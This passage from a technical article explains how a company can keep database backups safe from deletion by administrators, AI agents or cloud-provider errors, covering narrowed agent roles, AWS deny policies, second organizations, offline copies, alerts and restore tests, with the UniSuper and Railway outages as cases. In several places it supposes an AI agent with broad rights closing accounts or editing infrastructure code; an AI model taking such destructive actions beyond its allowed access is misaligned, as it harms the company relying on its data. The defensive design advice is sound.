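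Railway restricts the agent's login instead. Users who connect an agent through Railway's MCP server choose which projects it can reach, and the tokens expire quickly. The agent could still make mistakes in the chosen projects, but the damage is limited to those projects.

The example company could similarly replace the agent's administrator rights with a narrower role. To open accounts and find savings, the agent needs permission to create accounts and read bills. It does not need to close or remove accounts, enter the backup account, or change policies or its own permissions. A person could make any cost-saving changes that require those rights.

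## Placing backups beyond one organization's administrators

Narrowing the AI agent's role protects the example company from that agent, but any other administrator in the management account can still close the backup account. The company can limit who has that power, or it can keep a copy that nobody in the organization controls. That copy could be in a second organization with the same cloud provider, at a different provider, or on an offline disk or tape.

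### Restricting the management account

AWS's *Best practices for the management account* says companies should use the management account only for tasks that no other account can perform, and give access only to people who need to change the organization. They should also check every month or quarter who has access to the email address, password, second sign-in factor and phone number behind it. Recovering the root login should not depend on one person.

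For the example company, this means moving the agent into a member account and delegating to it only the tasks it needs. Some delegated roles, such as those for StackSets and IAM Identity Center, still give access to the backup account, so the agent should not get them.

Organizations that customers create in the AWS console after 10 July 2026 get, by default, a service control policy (SCP) at the root that stops member accounts from leaving or closing themselves. Customers have to add the policy by hand to older organizations and to those they create from the command line.

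This SCP stops the backup owner, as well as a thief, from taking the backup account out of the organization. A company with a new organization may plan to transfer the account out in an emergency without knowing that, as AWS explains, leaving now requires action by the management account or a delegated administrator.

### A policy that denies closure

Since SCPs do not bind the management account, the company has to attach a policy to the identities there. AWS uses two similar names for closing an account. `account:CloseAccount` is an account closing itself, and `organizations:CloseAccount` is the management account closing a member. AWS gives a policy that denies both. A narrower version, based on an example from AWS's cloud operations blog, protects only accounts with a certain tag:

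```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "organizations:CloseAccount",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/purpose": "backup" }
  }
}
```

The company should deny `organizations:RemoveAccountFromOrganization` for the backup account as well, because removal ends the nightly copies.

If a manager asks an administrator or an agent to close unused accounts, this policy makes AWS refuse the request for the backup account. That is probably its main value. Several people can still undo it:

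- Anyone who can edit policies in the management account can detach it.
- Anyone who can create a role there can create one without the policy.
- Anyone who can change account tags can remove the tag. Listing the account's number in the policy instead, which AWS also suggests, closes this gap.
- The management account's root user is exempt, because AWS does not let customers attach such policies to a root login.

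A company can take all these permissions away from its everyday administrators and keep them only on one emergency login, protected by a physical key in a safe. This reduces the number of identities that can destroy the backups to one or two, but it can't reach zero because somebody has to be able to run the organization. The same is true of Global Administrators in Azure and super administrators in Google Cloud.

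### Getting a copy into a second AWS organization

AWS recommends a second organization for recovery, with an approval team that can approve access to the air-gapped vault. This gives the company a second way to reach its backups, but they still belong to an account in the first organization. AWS says that if an attacker gains root access to the backup account or the management account, the backups "remain safely stored" while the company works with AWS Support. If the attacker has closed the backup account, the backups remain safe for only 90 days.

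For its backups to survive permanent account closure, the company needs a copy owned by an account in the second organization. AWS Backup cannot copy backups there directly, but there are at least three workarounds.

Once the approval team grants access to the vault, the recovery account can copy backups for itself or for other accounts in its own organization, according to AWS's *Administrator tasks*. An account that has access only through AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM) can restore backups but cannot copy them. AWS intends approval for emergencies, but only the team can withdraw access once granted, so one vote could probably allow regular copies for years, though the company would need a script to start them. If the copies go to an ordinary vault, AWS requires a customer managed key, which the company should create in the second organization.

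**Restoring and backing up again.** The backup account shares its air-gapped vault with the recovery account through AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM). Once a week, a program in the recovery account restores the newest backup to a temporary database and checks it. A backup plan in the second organization then backs up that database to a locked vault there, and the program deletes the database. The company pays for a few hours of database time, but every copy it keeps has passed a restore test. An intruder in the backup account could end the share, which would stop new copies without affecting the old ones.

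An account keeps its backups when it changes organizations, so the company could fill a backup account, transfer it to the second organization and start another. Doing this routinely is cumbersome, but it works well for a single copy, perhaps one made before a risky migration.

For the example company, restoring and backing up again seems the best of these options, because the program would detect a broken key or an unreadable backup within a week.

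### Second tenants and Google Cloud organizations

Azure Backup works only within one tenant. To send regular copies to another tenant, the company has to export the database to files and move them with its own program or third-party backup software.

That program should run in the second tenant and fetch the files. If production sent them instead, it would need a login for the second tenant, which an intruder in production could steal. The program's login to production should only allow it to read the exports.

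Google Cloud makes this easiest, because a vault that allows access from any organization can take backups directly from production, without an export. That setting also raises the risk of theft.

### What the second organization must not share with the first

Keeping backups in a second organization protects them only if the first organization's administrators cannot get into the second. If the company's chief engineer administers both, an agent working in the engineer's session also has administrator access to both.

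Sign-in is the most obvious thing to separate. AWS recommends that the recovery organization use an identity service from a different vendor than the main organization uses. This service can be small because it only needs accounts for the approvers.

The second organization also needs its own payment card, so that it keeps running if the first organization's billing account is closed. Somebody has to notice when that card expires. The root login's email address should use a domain that the company registers and hosts outside the first organization. Otherwise, closing a production account could cut off the mailbox the company needs to sign in.

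Whoever sets this up should also share the approval team with the recovery account in advance, because they can share it during an incident only if they still have access to the account that owns the team. AWS suggests keeping the vault's address in several places, including offline. It also offers an SCP that limits which approval teams anyone can assign to a vault. This would stop an intruder in the backup account from assigning a team of accomplices to a vault that has no approval team.

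The second organization should also have no network link to production, because Storm-0501 moved from one Azure tenant to another through a company's internal networks.

### UniSuper and the deleted private cloud

In May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost the private cloud that ran many of its systems. The private cloud was on Google Cloud VMware Engine, which runs VMware virtual machines on Google's hardware. No UniSuper administrator caused the loss, so the case is evidence about the risk of depending on a provider rather than the risk from hostile administrators.

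Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud to early 2023, when Google's staff set it up with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system filled in a fixed term of one year and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google sent warnings only for deletions a customer had requested.

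In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said it had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion removed both. But Google later said the deletion affected one private cloud, spread over two zones in one region, and left UniSuper's other private clouds and its projects unharmed. UniSuper now refers readers to Google's account as a clarification, so the "geographies" were probably the two zones. In either account, the duplicates did not help because one deletion covered them all.

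UniSuper credited backups with another provider for limiting the loss. Google said that backups in its own Cloud Storage, in the same region, had also survived, and that these and third-party backup software were instrumental in the recovery. Both accounts can be true, but since the copies in Cloud Storage survived, the case does not prove that UniSuper would have lost its data without a second provider. In its review of the outage, UniSuper (2025) reported that an outside audit had found its multi-cloud backup arrangements crucial to restoring data quickly.

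Recovery was still slow. According to UniSuper's (2024) updates, the first notice went out on 2 May. Members could sign in again on 9 May, but many balances were out of date and they couldn't make transactions online. The mobile app was back by 13 May, and the last member services were back on 15 May. UniSuper says it recovered fully within 14 days. Teams from both companies worked around the clock to restore hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

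The May statement said the backups had "minimised" data loss, while the 2025 review says UniSuper lost no member data. Perhaps staff recovered the missing transactions later.

### A different provider

A more recent case gives a stronger reason to use a second provider. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the production account of Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the action affected many Google Cloud accounts and that nobody warned the customers first. If a company had kept both its organizations on Google Cloud, the same action might have suspended both.

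Railway got its account back 10 minutes after its engineers found the cause, yet the outage lasted about eight hours. The disks, servers and network each had to be recovered separately. Railway also ran customers' software on AWS and on its own hardware. Those machines kept running but became unreachable because the system that directed traffic to them was on Google Cloud.

InfoQ (2026) reported that Railway's customers could not reach their database backups during the outage because the dashboard and API were both down. A customer with a copy outside Railway could have started a restore that evening.

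The example company should therefore check that it can restore from the second provider without relying on AWS. If decrypting the copies requires a key from AWS, the second provider adds little protection. The company also has to decide where it would run the restored database. UniSuper rebuilt its private cloud at Google, but a company that AWS had suspended might not be able to rebuild at AWS.

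Some backup products from other companies still store data with the customer's existing cloud provider. Veeam, a backup software company, sells locked storage outside the customer's AWS account. The customer's administrators don't control that storage account, so closing the customer's own accounts should not delete the backups. But Veeam keeps them in Amazon S3, so a serious failure at AWS could affect both the customer's copy and Veeam's.

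A second provider also takes more work than a second organization. The company has to export the database, encrypt the files, send them and set up a time lock under a different set of rules. Staff who know AWS well may configure the other cloud badly, and a storage bucket that anyone can read would be worse than having no copy there.

### An offline copy

An offline copy is on a disk or tape that somebody has disconnected and put away. Nobody can delete it by logging in, because no system can reach it. An administrator or agent would have to persuade a person to fetch it first.

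A company can make an offline copy by restoring a recent backup, checking it, exporting the database to an encrypted disk and taking the disk to another building. The encryption key should be kept apart from the disk, on paper or on a hardware device, and at least two people should know where it is. If the only copy of the key is in AWS, closing the account that holds it could make the disk unreadable.

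Disks fail without warning, so somebody has to read the copy back periodically. Restores are also slower. At a steady 1 gigabit per second, uploading 1 terabyte (TB) takes about 2.2 hours, which is tolerable, but 100 TB would take more than nine days. Because each copy takes an employee's time, most companies would make one monthly at best and could lose a month of transactions.

### The designs against the four losses

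The table shows what an administrator of the first organization can still do, assuming that nobody has administrator rights on both sides.

| Design | Deletion | Key loss | Lockout | Expiry | Helps if the provider makes a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organization, restricted at the top | Yes, by lifting the restrictions and closing the account | Yes, if the customer manages the key | Yes | Yes | No |
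| Second organization, same provider | No | No, if the key is there too | No | Yes, by stopping new copies | Sometimes |
| Second provider | No | No, if the key is there too | No | Yes, by stopping new copies | Yes |
| Offline copy | No | No, if the key is offline too | No | The copy remains but gets older | Yes |

No design prevents expiry, because every new copy comes from production, and whoever controls production can stop the copying and let the existing backups expire. The second organization's administrators can also cause all four losses in its vault, so the company should lock that vault as well.

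### What the extra copies cost

Suppose the database takes up 1 TB and every copy is full, as Aurora copies are. The cost depends mainly on how much data the company stores and transfers.

| Schedule | Copies kept | Data stored | Data moved each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly, kept 35 days | 35 | 35 TB | 30 TB |
| Weekly, kept 35 days | 5 | 5 TB | About 4.3 TB |
| Monthly, kept one year | 12 | 12 TB | 1 TB |

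If storing 1 TB for a month costs *s* and moving 1 TB costs *t*, the nightly schedule costs 35*s* + 30*t* a month. The weekly schedule costs 5*s* + 4.3*t*, a seventh as much whatever the two prices are. The monthly schedule costs 12*s* + *t*, so it is cheaper than the weekly one only if moving a terabyte costs more than about twice as much as storing it for a month.

Both prices vary with the provider, the Region and the type of storage. Within one Region, *t* may be small or zero, but it is usually higher when data leaves the provider. Veeam charges a flat rate per terabyte that includes retrievals and outgoing transfers, so the bill for a large restore is easier to predict.

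For the example company, nightly copies in the first organization and weekly copies in the second seem a sensible combination. The nightly copies cover ordinary accidents. If an administrator destroys everything in the first organization, the company loses up to a week of transactions. Copying nightly to the second organization as well would reduce that to a day, but would cost seven times as much as copying weekly.

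### Is a second organization worth it?

Keeping everything in one organization, as AWS's reference design does, is normal practice, and there are good reasons not to add a second. Nobody works in the second organization day to day, so people may not notice when the payment card expires, the person with the root login changes jobs, or the approvers stop reading their email. The second organization also holds a complete copy of the customer database, which a thief who finds a forgotten login could steal undetected.

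However, a company can find and fix neglect by signing in once a month, but signing in does not remove the management account's power to close the backup account, which comes with the organization. If every copy is under one management account, a single mistaken or hostile command starts the 90 days for all of them.

A company that could not survive losing its database should keep backups in a second cloud organization, with two named people who look after it. A company that can't spare two people would do better with a monthly offline copy, which is less current but doesn't require anyone to maintain logins or payment cards.

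### Alerts that leave the organization

An alert is useful only if it reaches somebody whom the administrator causing the problem can't silence. These are the changes most worth an alert:

| | Closure | Removal or transfer | Changes to policies and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | `CloseAccount` | `RemoveAccountFromOrganization`, or the account missing from the list | `DetachPolicy`, `DisablePolicyType`, and `UpdateGlobalSettings` in AWS Backup |
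| Azure | Cancelled subscription | Subscription moved to another tenant | Elevated access and new Owners |
| Google Cloud | Project shut down | Project moved to another organization | Deleted liens and new Owners |

AWS publishes a ready-made design for account-closure alerts, but warns that people with access to the management account may be able to disable them. It suggests protecting the alerts with a permissions boundary, which limits what an identity can do. This helps against everyday administrators, but an administrator who can change the boundary can still turn the alerts off.

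The company can get around this by having a program in the management account send a short message to the second organization every hour. If the messages stop, a program in the second organization phones someone. The call should go to a person with the authority to contact AWS Support, at a number that doesn't depend on the company's phone system.

The second organization can also check the age of its newest copy without help from the first. With weekly copies, an alarm that goes off when the newest copy is eight days old would catch most ways of stopping them. If somebody had closed the AWS backup account just after a copy arrived, the company would still have 82 days to reopen it when the alarm went off. On Google Cloud, it would have 22 days to restore the project.

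### Testing a restore without the management account

Most restore tests cover the loss of a database while everything else still works. AWS Backup can run such tests on a schedule, and they are worth having. However, they would not detect that the only person who can open the recovery account signs in through the organization, and so would be locked out if the company lost it.

A harder test starts from the assumption that nobody can sign in to any account in the first organization. Company email, chat and the shared password store are off limits too if they depend on it. The team then tries to do the following:

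1. Sign in to the second organization.
2. Find the vault's address in the offline notes.
3. Restore the newest copy into an empty account.
4. Rebuild the network and the application around it.
5. Replace every password and access key that the old systems used.
6. Check the data and let a few test users in.

AWS recommends rebuilding the infrastructure from code, restoring only the data from backup and issuing new credentials. This assumes the attacker has not changed the code. If the company keeps its only Terraform files in a repository the agent can edit, the rebuilt system could contain the same mistake that destroyed the original. A copy of the files should go to the second organization with each week's backup.

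A restored database that opens may still be damaged. AWS suggests scanning for malware, checking the database for consistency and comparing the configuration with a known good version. It recommends starting with the newest backup from before the attack and going back one at a time until a copy passes. Five weekly copies cover only about a month, so the company may want to keep a few monthly ones too.

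Someone who did not set up the second organization should run the test from the written instructions at least once a year. In a real emergency, the person who wrote them may be on holiday, or the intruder may be using that person's administrator login.
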